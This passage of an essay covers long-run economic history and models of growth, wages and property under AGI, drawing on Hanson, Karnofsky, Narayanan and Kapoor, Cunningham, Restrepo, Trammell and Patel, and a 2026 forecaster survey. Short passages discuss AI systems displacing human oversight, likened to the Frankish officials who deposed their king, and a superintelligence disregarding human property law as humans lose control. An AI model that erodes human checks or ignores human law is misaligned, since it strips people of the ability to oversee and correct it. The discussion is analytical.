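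The models are also fragile in other ways. Hanson tried a second one, a simple sum of four modes, which fits the past almost as well as his preferred model (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%). It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. He also tested what each model would have predicted in 1900 for the following century. World output grew 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the four-mode sum and only 22-fold from his preferred model. His preferred model has since overestimated growth. When two modes are equal in size, its formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of theirs, which implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years around 2020, but the economy took 19 years to double to its 2019 size.

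A curve like Roodman's has also been badly wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The forecast depended on people continuing to have more children as the world grew richer. They stopped doing so, and by 2020 population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* set off a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel's preferred alternative to smooth acceleration was that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate. Roodman defended the use of long-run models but conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, because an economy as large as that of 1820 is somewhat unlikely under his own model when it is fitted to data up to 1700. He gave significant weight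 to the possibility that all those episodes are in the past. He also said the data were so poor that elaborate statistics might teach us no more than informal argument does.

Better data might rule out smooth acceleration, but they are unlikely to remove the industrial jump. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says nobody disputes that the modern phase is far shorter and faster than the ones before it. That is enough to refute the intuition that economies naturally grow by a few percent a year, but not to predict another jump, let alone its size or date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the very long acceleration or to the recent slowdown, and the ancient figures will not settle that.

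### Why present growth can't last

Another of Karnofsky's arguments needs no ancient data. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be larger than today's by this factor:

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

Even in 8,200 years, no one could leave our galaxy without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. People have already been farming for longer than 8,200 years.

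The natural objection is that economic value doesn't need matter. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one, so perhaps people could keep getting richer with the same materials. Karnofsky discusses this at length in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. His original essay already allows that such an economy is imaginable, but only if life and society change far more than they have in all of history so far. So even if steady growth could continue this way, it would not bring the familiar future we associate with it. He also cites a calculation about energy, to which the objection applies less. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it will match the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

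Karnofsky sees three ways for present growth to end: it could slow into stagnation, accelerate until it reaches the limits on growth, or collapse in a catastrophe. Explosive growth would be brief because of those limits. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

The argument is a weak guide to the present century because it concerns growth over thousands of years. Growth could fade so gradually that no generation noticed, and a saver could assume modest growth until 2070 without considering the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. But the arithmetic does show that business as usual can't be permanent, so predictions of change don't have to overcome a presumption that it is.

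### What changed in people's lives

A growth rate is a poor guide to how people lived. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human well-being that go back to 1000 BCE and settled on six:

- life expectancy
- income per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- energy use per person
- military power, as a stand-in for technology in general
- the share of people who live in a democracy

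By his estimates, all six measures changed little for some 2,800 years, then began to improve sharply soon after 1800. Life expectancy probably varied by about five years before industrialization, and by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. Average income, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of the world's population but made no lasting difference to any of the measures. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history changed them nearly as much.

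The figures from before the industrial revolution are less reliable than the later ones. For life expectancy and poverty, he draws a slowly rising line to represent what historians generally believe. The figures for energy and military power cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the improvements, though he thinks this is quite plausibly wrong. Still, errors in the early figures would have to be enormous to account for a change of this size.

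The change was much less dramatic for the people living through it. The economist N. F. R. Crafts, cited by Econlib, estimated that British income per person, in 1970 dollars, rose from about $400 in 1760 to $430 in 1800, which is less than 0.2% a year. It then rose to $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860. *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reports that some economists think real wages grew too slowly to make up for the harm industrialisation did, leaving the people who lived through it worse off than earlier generations. The adoption of farming may have been worse still. Cold Takes guesses that it lowered the quality of life, as more people came to live under strict hierarchies or in slavery.

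A British mother in 1770 who expected her daughter to live much as she did was roughly right about income, even though she lived at the start of the largest economic change on record. If AI changed society at the same pace, people would have time to adjust most of their practical intuitions. The discontinuity view therefore holds only if the change is fast as well as large.

Muehlhauser also wanted to measure happiness and the quality of people's relationships, but he found no usable long-run data for either. This gap is awkward because, according to the continuity view, these parts of life should change the least. We have to rely on less exact evidence for them.

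Someone in England in 1520 who tried to predict work, worship, family size or the law in 2020 would have got nearly everything wrong. Most English people worked on the land in 1520, and only about one worker in a hundred does now. Under Elizabeth I the law fined people who stayed away from church, while in the 2021 census fewer than half the people of England and Wales called themselves Christian. Women had about five children on average around 1800 and have fewer than two today. Until 1870 a wife's wages legally belonged to her husband.

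They would have done better with family life, status and friendship. The historian Peter Laslett found that long before factories, most English households consisted of parents and their children, without grandparents or cousins. Tudor laws reserved certain furs and silks for people of high rank, who would have understood an expensive watch as a sign of status. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne described a grief over the death of his closest friend that modern readers recognise.

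This evidence probably makes the past look more familiar than it was, because people go on reading the old books in which they recognise themselves. Customs also changed, and people now marry for different reasons, divorce more easily and raise fewer children. Most of what lasted was what people wanted from one another. So the record suggests that predictive intuitions about how people will earn a living or organise a state failed badly over five centuries, while those about envy, loyalty and love held up fairly well.

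### Five centuries in five years

Kokotajlo's thought experiment compresses these five centuries of English history into five years of an observer's life. A child born on New Year's Day would be an adult by early March, and a five-year parliament would last 18 days. By the end of the fourth year, the observer has moved to a city, works in a factory and knows people who argue for atheism, communism and votes for everyone.

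The example shows how badly recent experience can mislead when change speeds up. Someone who judged by the first year, when state religions changed, would have expected a lot of political change but no railways. The example also shows how much real societies relied on new generations to adapt to change. About eighteen generations lived through these five centuries, and each grew up thinking normal what its grandparents had found strange, while Kokotajlo's observer has to make all those adjustments alone.

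To apply the example to AI, we have to assume that machines could make centuries' worth of discoveries in a few years. Faster thinking would speed up much of that work, but crops and clinical trials would still take time. We also have to assume that the next five centuries of research would yield as much as the last five.

The story also assumes, less obviously, that only the observer is slow. The priests, judges, voters and farmers all live at normal speed, so they adapt to each invention over decades, as they really did. With AI, the machines would be fast and every human would be slow.

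This difference could make the experience worse than the story suggests, since the observer would have no well-adapted society to join. But it could also mean that human customs change less. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that ethics and norms may change more slowly than technology, so a society with strong protections for animals might keep them through an explosion of progress. If English views on religion or the rights of wives could change only as new generations grew up, five years of rapid invention would not have been enough to change them. People might then have the technology of 2500 while keeping roughly today's morals.

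The story is also limited because humans make every important decision in it, from the dissolution of the monasteries to the First World War. It shows how it might feel to be left behind by other people, which is easier to imagine than being left behind by machines.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the most developed version of the continuity view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both changed society enormously, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Their argument is about the stages between a discovery and its effects.

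AI progress begins with invention, when researchers find better methods and train more capable models, which can happen very quickly. Developers then have to turn a model into an application that works reliably, and this takes much longer for anything dangerous. Self-driving cars performed impressively in demonstrations many years before companies could run them without a driver, because their makers had to collect experience on real roads without killing people. The last stage is diffusion, when the technology spreads through firms, institutions and daily life. People have to learn new skills, firms have to reorganise and governments have to rewrite rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, however quickly researchers improve the models.

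Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a program that hospitals bought to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases, and failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such programs slowly.

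The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It disputed that AI progress has built-in speed limits and argued that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. Doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. AI research can also accelerate inside a few companies before hospitals or courts have changed. The point about adoption is less convincing. A reader of the group's blog objected that how quickly ChatGPT gained users is poor evidence, since its launch may have been a well-marketed release of something long in development. User counts also don't show how much work people hand over to chatbots. The point about AI research is harder to answer, because an AI company needs very little outside permission to automate its own research.

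Later in 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived in the near future. With this concession, Narayanan and Kapoor's case is mostly about whether and how soon such systems will arrive, and they don't use it to describe the world afterwards. Using their argument to predict ordinary food regulation under superintelligence takes it further than they do. Dickens, whose 2026 essay cites the AI Futures Project's reply, makes a similar complaint about animal advocates who put AI in the same category as the steam engine.

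### Whether judgement is like electricity

AI that replaces human judgement may not belong in the same class as electricity. Electrification took forty years because engineers had to work out how to use motors well, and owners had to wait until it was worth scrapping buildings and machines that still worked. Motors themselves could not solve either problem. AGI in the strict sense could do the engineers' work itself, and its robots could make new buildings cheaper, so it might avoid much of this delay.

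Greater intelligence shortens the wait for permission only if the people in charge agree to decide faster or somebody bypasses them. A hospital can turn down a program however clever it is, and a regulator can take three years over a decision that a machine could make in a second. We should therefore expect change to be very uneven, fastest where a single owner can decide, as in a software company, and slowest where many people hold a veto.

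Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the power to overrule AI systems. They think human work will increasingly consist of telling these systems what to do and checking the results, partly because unsupervised systems would be bad business. Their critics expect competition to reduce human oversight, because once the machines are better and faster, every human check takes time and improves little. The history of technology doesn't settle the disagreement, because no plough, engine or motor could supervise itself, and so no earlier society had to choose whether to give up that job.

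The history of delegation may be a better comparison. The early Frankish kings left the work of government to their chief officials for generations, and in 751 one of those officials, Pepin, deposed the king and took the crown. Modern shareholders also leave nearly every decision to managers who know far more than they do, yet most shareholders still receive their dividends. Courts, auditors and rival managers protect them, and these are all human and outside the control of the managers they check. If AI systems did the checking as well as the managing, shareholders would be in a position more like that of the Frankish kings.

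## What economic models and forecasters expect if machines can do all work

No earlier economy had machines that could do every job, so the history of farming and industry can't show what would happen to growth or wages in one. Economists have to use models or ask well-informed people what they expect. A textbook model implies that output would soon double every year or two, but economists in a 2026 survey mostly expected growth of about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even after rapid AI progress.

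### A hundred million extra workers

The simplest way to model AGI is to count it as labour. The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay from 2026, does this with a formula from introductory economics. He used to work at OpenAI, and he writes that he normally meets alarm about technology with reassuring parallels from history, but feels unable to do so here. The formula is:

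$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. The exponents reflect that workers have long received roughly two thirds of income and the owners of capital one third.

Cunningham supposes that the United States has 100 million AIs, each able to replace one person in any job, and that their number doubles every year. He gets the starting figure from the number of high-end AI chips likely to exist in 2030. If the country's 170 million or so human workers carry on alongside the AIs and the amount of capital stays fixed, the formula gives these growth rates:

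| Year | AI workers (millions) | All workers (millions) | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 270 | |
| 1 | 200 | 370 | 23% |
| 2 | 400 | 570 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 970 | 43% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,770 | 49% |

If labour doubles annually, growth approaches 59% a year as the AIs come to outnumber people, because doubling *L* multiplies output by $2^{2/3}$, about 1.59. The draft's figure of one third a year doesn't follow from the formula and understates his case.

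Capital wouldn't stay fixed, since people would invest some of the extra output. In the long run capital would grow as fast as labour, and output would then double every year. Cunningham expects this "pretty soon", but it could take about a decade. Suppose capital starts at three times annual output and wears out at 5% a year, and people invest a fifth of output. Growth is then about 45% in the third year and doesn't pass 80% until the ninth.

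The essay says little about wages, but they fall under this formula. Each worker, human or artificial, earns two thirds of output divided by the number of workers. If capital is fixed, output in the third year is 2.3 times its starting level, but there are 3.6 times as many workers, so pay per worker is about 35% lower. Human workers' share of national income drops from 42% to 12%, and the rest of labour's two thirds goes to whoever owns the AIs.

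Better technology could offset the fall in pay. In a standard model that Cunningham borrows from the economist Charles Jones, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the growth rate of the research workforce. If that workforce grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast, or roughly 20% a year instead of 1%.

### How much slow adoption would help

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that firms and governments need decades to adopt a new technology. Cunningham tries to show that growth could be explosive even with slow adoption. He assumes that potential output doubles every year and that it takes 20 years to close half of any gap between potential and actual output, or about 3.4% of the gap each year. After five years potential output is 32 times its starting level, so closing even 3.4% of the gap adds a lot of output. Actual output grows by 3% in the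 first year, 10% in the second and 55% in the fifth, by which time it has nearly tripled.

With the growth rates in the table, though, potential output wouldn't double from the start, and after five years it would be only about 5.4 times its starting level. In that case, actual output would be about 30% higher after five years and nearly twice as high after seven. Slow adoption could therefore keep growth looking fairly ordinary for the first two or three years, so ordinary growth in those years wouldn't show that nothing much was happening.

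The calculation also assumes that people adopt new technology in proportion to the amount not yet in use. If that amount is 30 times as large, they make 30 times as many changes a year. That is unlikely where a human official must approve each change. Cunningham replies that regulations would have to hold output further and further below its potential, so the rewards for evading them would become enormous. His argument seems right for a factory that can move abroad, but weaker for a hospital.

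### Wages when computers can do the job

Restrepo (2025) gives a fuller account of wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, and each kind takes a certain amount of computing to replicate. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restaurants, the arts and the courts might be examples, and Restrepo suggests academic economics might be another.

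As computing becomes abundant, computers come to do all the bottleneck work, sometimes with people working beside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it isn't worth the computing. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

*Q* is the total amount of computing, *A* is the output each unit of it produces, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill *s*, and $c_s$ is the computing that would replace one of them. In today's economy, machines and workers multiply each other's output, so a worker with more machines is worth more. The plus sign in this formula means that their outputs are only added together, so extra computers don't raise anyone's pay. A person with skill *s* earns $A c_s$, the value of the computing they save.

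If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes $30 worth of computing, the nurse earns $30 an hour, and still earns $30 when the economy is a thousand times larger. The labour share, the part of national income paid to human workers, falls towards zero as the economy grows, even though the wage hasn't fallen. For example, if total wages stay at 60 while the economy grows from 100 to 1,000, the labour share drops from 60% to 6%.

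Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they work in the wider economy instead, their labour must be worth at least as much there. But this argument assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to bid against data centres for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if land and energy are scarce, though he expects AGI to make them more plentiful too. The argument also applies only to total wages, so a translator's pay could still fall if the skill becomes cheap to replicate.

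Wages do better in Restrepo's model when AI also does science. Technology then improves as computing grows, and since better technology also makes human work more productive, the equations imply that wages keep rising. They rise more slowly than output, so labour's share of income still falls towards zero. Growth doesn't explode in this version either, but Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. That assumption would fail if AIs and robots could build chip factories faster and faster.

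How wages change on the way to full automation depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise steadily. If computing is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate some tasks, wages change abruptly. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn unusually high pay, because their labor is still scarce while everything else has become abundant. Once someone finds a way to automate their last remaining task, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing needed to do it. These workers could easily mistake a rising salary for a sign that their jobs are safe.

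Restrepo's figures also suggest that Cunningham's hundred million AI workers might arrive later than 2030. A high-end AI chip performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, and Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, each AI worker would need between 10 and 1,000 chips. With yearly doubling, that would delay the hundred million AI workers by roughly three to ten years. An AI that didn't have to imitate a brain might need far less computing.

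### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Many economists argue that people should always have something to sell, even if machines can do everything better. They extend an argument from David Ricardo, who showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The better country gains most by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest.

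This is true, but it doesn't determine how much people will earn. Suppose that in an hour a person can make one medical diagnosis or write ten letters, while an AI can make 100 diagnoses or write 100 letters. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole diagnosis for each letter it writes. The person gives up only a tenth of one, so people should write the letters.

If the number of AIs is fixed, a person can earn a lot by writing letters. An AI could make one diagnosis in the time it takes to write a letter, so a letter can trade for up to one diagnosis. A person who writes ten letters an hour could therefore earn as much as ten diagnoses, compared with the one they could make themselves in that time. But anyone who can copy the AI will keep making copies as long as an AI earns more than it costs to run. Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run and writes 100 letters in that time. No one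 will pay more than a cent for a letter, so the person will earn at most ten cents an hour. Writing letters is still the person's best-paid work, but it doesn't pay enough to buy food.

Restrepo points out that in the textbook theory of trade, a large enough country may produce both goods itself, and its costs then set their prices. If AIs can multiply and people can't, humanity would be in the position of the small country, which has to accept those prices.

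In this example, the person's wage is always a tenth of what an hour of AI costs. If that hour costs $1,000, they would earn $100, so comparative advantage protects people better when AI is expensive. Computing can stay expensive even as better chips become available. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because smarter models had made each chip more useful. But high rents also encourage companies to build more chips, and the person's wage would fall along with the rent.

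### Bottlenecks

Economists who expect more modest growth usually point to bottlenecks. If a product takes ten hours of work and AI does nine of them instantly, a firm can make ten times as much with the same staff, but no more until it automates the tenth hour.

In an economy, bottlenecks work through prices. Goods that machines make in vast quantities become cheap, and people spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce, so the slow sectors determine how fast the economy grows. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed what happens when firms automate one task after another. According to Cunningham's summary, they found that growth can stay ordinary if the tasks are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. They also found that automating research tasks could make growth explosive.

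Computing is good evidence for this. Patel says the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, even though, according to a result he cites from Charles Jones, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, gave him a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months. Anyone who foresaw the trillionfold increase and expected a similar change in living standards would have been badly wrong.

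Cunningham answers that human bottlenecks disappear by definition once AI can do every task. He reads recent papers by Jones and by Joshua Gans as predicting modest effects only because they put AGI decades away. He is right about human work, since an economy where one task in ten still needs a person hasn't yet reached AGI in the strict sense.

Other bottlenecks would remain, because land and minerals are limited, experiments take time, and people may refuse permission. How much these limit growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace what is scarce. Suppose natural resources are fixed and earn a tenth of income, and firms can replace them with capital and labour as easily as the formula above allows. Doubling everything else each year would then still raise output by about 87% a year ($2^{0.9} \approx 1.87$). If instead every product needed a fixed amount of some mineral, output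 could grow no faster than the supply of that mineral. There is little evidence from the present economy about which case would be closer to the truth when production is a thousand times larger. An economist can therefore accept that AI does every job and still reasonably expect growth to slow, but it is hard to say when.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who expects a relatively slow take-off, argues that IQ is only loosely related to wages, so intelligence may be worth less than AI researchers think. Cunningham replies that his own example only adds workers of ordinary ability, which answers the objection for that example. Cowen's point is stronger against forecasts in which a few superhuman minds transform the economy through their intelligence.

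Cunningham used to object that firms can already hire cheap labour online from anywhere in the world but use little of it, so output might not explode if that labour became free. He now thinks firms use little of it because of its quality, since many people do well-paid jobs entirely online. That is a fair answer for AGI in the strict sense, which could do those jobs too.

### Work that people want a person to do

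Some tasks might stay human because customers care who does them. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that a "relational sector" could remain scarce when everything else is cheap. In his account, this sector could include doctors as well as ballerinas. Machines might do nearly all of a doctor's work, including the insurance forms, while patients still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

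Imas tested this preference in an experiment where people spent real money on an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered far less for the human print, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks a unique print gives its buyer a connection with the artist, which a mass-produced one doesn't. The result supports the idea that people value human origin for its own sake, but it also suggests they value it less in products that look like commodities. The experiment only tested an art print, so it can't show whether people would feel the same way about services such as accounting.

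If people strongly prefer services performed by humans, wages could keep up with growth. People who always spent a fifth of their income on these services would spend twice as much on them whenever their income doubled. In an economy ten times as large as today's, about 6% of total spending would be enough to produce today's total wages if it went to these services.

Trammell doubts that the share would stay high. He imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 who expects more automation and reasons that once people have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want, they will spend the rest of their money on singers. Machines did make people richer, but they also provided many new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible part of what people spend. Trammell's central prediction is that the same will happen again, though he says it could go either way.

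Patel adds that only humans want a human barista. If an automated economy reinvests most of its output in more machines, people might spend a fifth of their incomes on one another's services and still receive a tiny share of total output. Cunningham points out that people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings for 200 years. He also notes that a preference for human service has more effect on who gets paid than on how much the machines produce.

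The best evidence for Imas's view is that earlier fears of this kind were wrong. Ricardo came to believe that machines would leave workers without jobs. Machines did take over most of the jobs he had in mind, but workers moved into services, which he hadn't foreseen. By Imas's account, the employment rate of prime-age Americans in 2026 was close to its record high.

Trammell's reply considerably weakens this precedent. He says that, in one sense, nothing has ever been completely automated. About half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics still goes to labour, counting the work that went into the machines used to make them and into the machines that made those. The labour share has held up for two centuries, but throughout that time every product contained a good deal of human work. With AGI, some products would contain none, and the precedent doesn't cover that case.

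Imas doesn't claim to know how this will turn out. He told Patel that economists lack the necessary data because nobody has systematically measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of job. Surveys and experiments could begin to measure this now, although people's tastes might change once they had grown up with machines that were better company.

### What forecasters expect

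Published models of AI and growth give vastly different results, partly because they describe different technologies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will realistically add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Anton Korinek's model of a world with AGI, in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

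Karger and colleagues asked people separately how fast AI would progress and what would follow at each speed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with university economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the economists came from the group the researchers classed as well known.

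Respondents considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI agents can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can work in any home in the world, and will fix the plumbing if it fails while they are washing up. People mostly set the overall direction. The instructions said the scenarios described "AI capabilities, not adoption", and that regulation or social norms might delay the systems' use. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

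The table gives each group's median forecasts for the United States. The bracketed ranges run from the median of the respondents' own 10th percentile forecasts to the median of their 90th percentile forecasts.

| Group | Annual growth 2045–49, overall forecast | Annual growth 2025–29, if rapid | Annual growth 2045–49, if rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
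| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 57.7% |

About 62% of American adults were in the labour force in early 2026. A fall to 55% would be large, but the level was similar in the past, when fewer women had paid jobs. Growth of 3.5% would be slower than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. If AI progressed rapidly, economists also expected the labour share to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, and unemployment to be 6%. Low unemployment wouldn't show that workers were doing well. Imas mentions that when American telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, the operators found other work, but at lower pay.

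### Why the forecasts are so modest

Most of the effects of AGI would come after the period covered by the 2025–29 figures, because that period ends at the beginning of 2030 and the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Only the forecasts for 2045–49 conflict with Cunningham's model, because by then the AI in the rapid scenario would have existed for at least 14 years.

Respondents' other answers make it unlikely that they expected a huge boom in the 2030s that was over by 2045. Economists put median household income in 2050 at $100,000 after rapid progress, compared with about $80,600 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation, which is growth of about 0.8% a year. The gains from a boom could have gone entirely to the rich, but nothing in the survey suggests that economists had this in mind.

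Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These obstacles are real, and economists know more about them than most AI researchers do. They clearly expected very slow adoption, since they forecast that people would use generative AI in only 62% of working hours in 2050, even after rapid progress. But slow adoption alone can't hold growth at 3.5% for long if potential output is doubling every year and adoption speeds up as the gap widens. Economists would also have to believe that potential output grows slowly, or that institutions can absorb only so much change in a year, however much they stand to gain. Either belief is defensible, but these obstacles don't establish it.

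Some respondents probably imagined a weaker AI than Cunningham does. The survey counted a capability as achieved if using AI cost no more than a human professional's pay. An AI that cost 95% of a salary would meet that standard but save an employer very little, while Cunningham's model depends on producing hundreds of millions of AI workers. Karger and colleagues also report that respondents who departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. With weak robots, most physical work would still need people, and bottlenecks would matter a great deal. The researchers think such differences had a limited effect on the results.

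Growth figures can also be unremarkable even when new machines have changed a lot. Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", meaning that it doesn't count goods. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If machine-made goods doubled in a year but received only a tenth of spending, and nothing else grew, measured growth would be about 10%. But this isn't among the main reasons that Karger and colleagues report, so it probably explains little of the result.

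The remaining explanation is habit. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the chart of past growth that the survey's website showed beside each question. The forecasts for office work look like an example. Economists expected white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050 after rapid AI progress, almost exactly the 2025 share, even though in that scenario AI outperforms paralegals and bookkeepers and matches chief executives. The upper ends of the ranges also look suspiciously low. The typical economist saw only about a one in ten chance of growth above 7%, which is very confident for a forecast about an economy nobody has seen. AI experts disagreed more, and a quarter of them gave a central growth forecast of 10% or more.

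In the rapid scenario, the economists' median 10th percentile forecast for growth in 2045–49 was 1.0%, slightly higher than the 0.4% in their overall forecast. Cunningham says these pessimistic forecasts should have been lower in the rapid scenario if respondents had chosen moderate figures because AGI could lead to either a boom or a disaster.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed much more about the effects of a given level of AI than about how fast AI would progress. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about effects accounted for about 16% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement about progress for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. But if two economists pictured different machines when they read the word "rapid", any resulting difference in their forecasts would be counted as disagreement about effects.

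The survey is therefore better evidence about partial automation, with expensive AI and clumsy robots, than about AGI in the strict sense. Another survey could test this by asking economists what would stop output from growing if AI did every job for a hundredth of the human wage.

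## Whether property, money and law would keep their meaning

If machines could do every job, nearly all income would eventually go to the machines' owners, as in Restrepo's model. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Forethought (2026) finds this result in every canonical model of automation and growth. Ownership would then matter far more than it does now, but it would be less clear what would enforce it. To own something is to have a claim that courts, banks, police and neighbours honour, and at present humans fill all of those roles.

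### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty. In 2013 he argued that inequality keeps growing until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so when owners accumulated capital, each piece of it earned less and workers earned more. They think he will probably be right about the future, because robots stay useful however many of them there are. Their argument goes roughly like this:

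1. With full automation, every product has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a fair substitute, so capital can replace labour.
2. Extra capital then no longer raises wages or pushes returns down much, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.
3. People own very unequal amounts of capital to begin with.
4. Some owners save more than others, and the rich get better returns.
5. Wars and spendthrift heirs stop breaking up fortunes, because the world is more stable and trusts tie the heirs' hands.
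6. Governments don't redistribute wealth on a large scale.
7. So nearly everything ends up with people who were already rich when the change came, or their heirs, and among those with the most patient savers.

The third premise is the easiest to check. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, of which the poorer half of households own about 1%. Much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot economy.

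The fourth premise has the largest effect over time. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes in an economy where capital earns 50% a year. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other 80%, so their fortunes grow by 45% and 40% a year. After a century the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. Today the second family's grandchildren could close some of the gap by earning good salaries, but after full automation they couldn't. Poor countries would have the same problem. They have been catching up by giving imported equipment to workers who had little to work with, and this would stop helping once nobody needed the workers.

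Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital. It would have to be worldwide, since owners can move investments to wherever the tax is lowest. If capital earned 5% a year, an owner who responded to a new tax by making all new investments abroad would take around a decade to have twice as much there as at home. At 100%, it would take a year. Robot factories also need no local workforce, so owners could build them anywhere, perhaps in international waters or in space.

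### The missing premises

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows, but he thinks the argument has several premises that Trammell and Patel don't state. Humans have to survive, keep most of the capital, and invest it sensibly while surrounded by much better minds. Everyone has to respect private property without limit, up to the ownership of whole galaxies. A human government also has to be able to collect the tax. Mowshowitz considers these the premises most likely to fail, so he thinks the distribution of wealth among humans is probably the wrong thing to worry about.

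Yudkowsky asked why anyone presumes that a superintelligence would care how human law assigns property. He compared a legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raises a similar doubt in *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to suppose that AI would gain fantastic abilities while remaining under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control of it. If they didn't, he would expect abundance to considerably change how people understand property.

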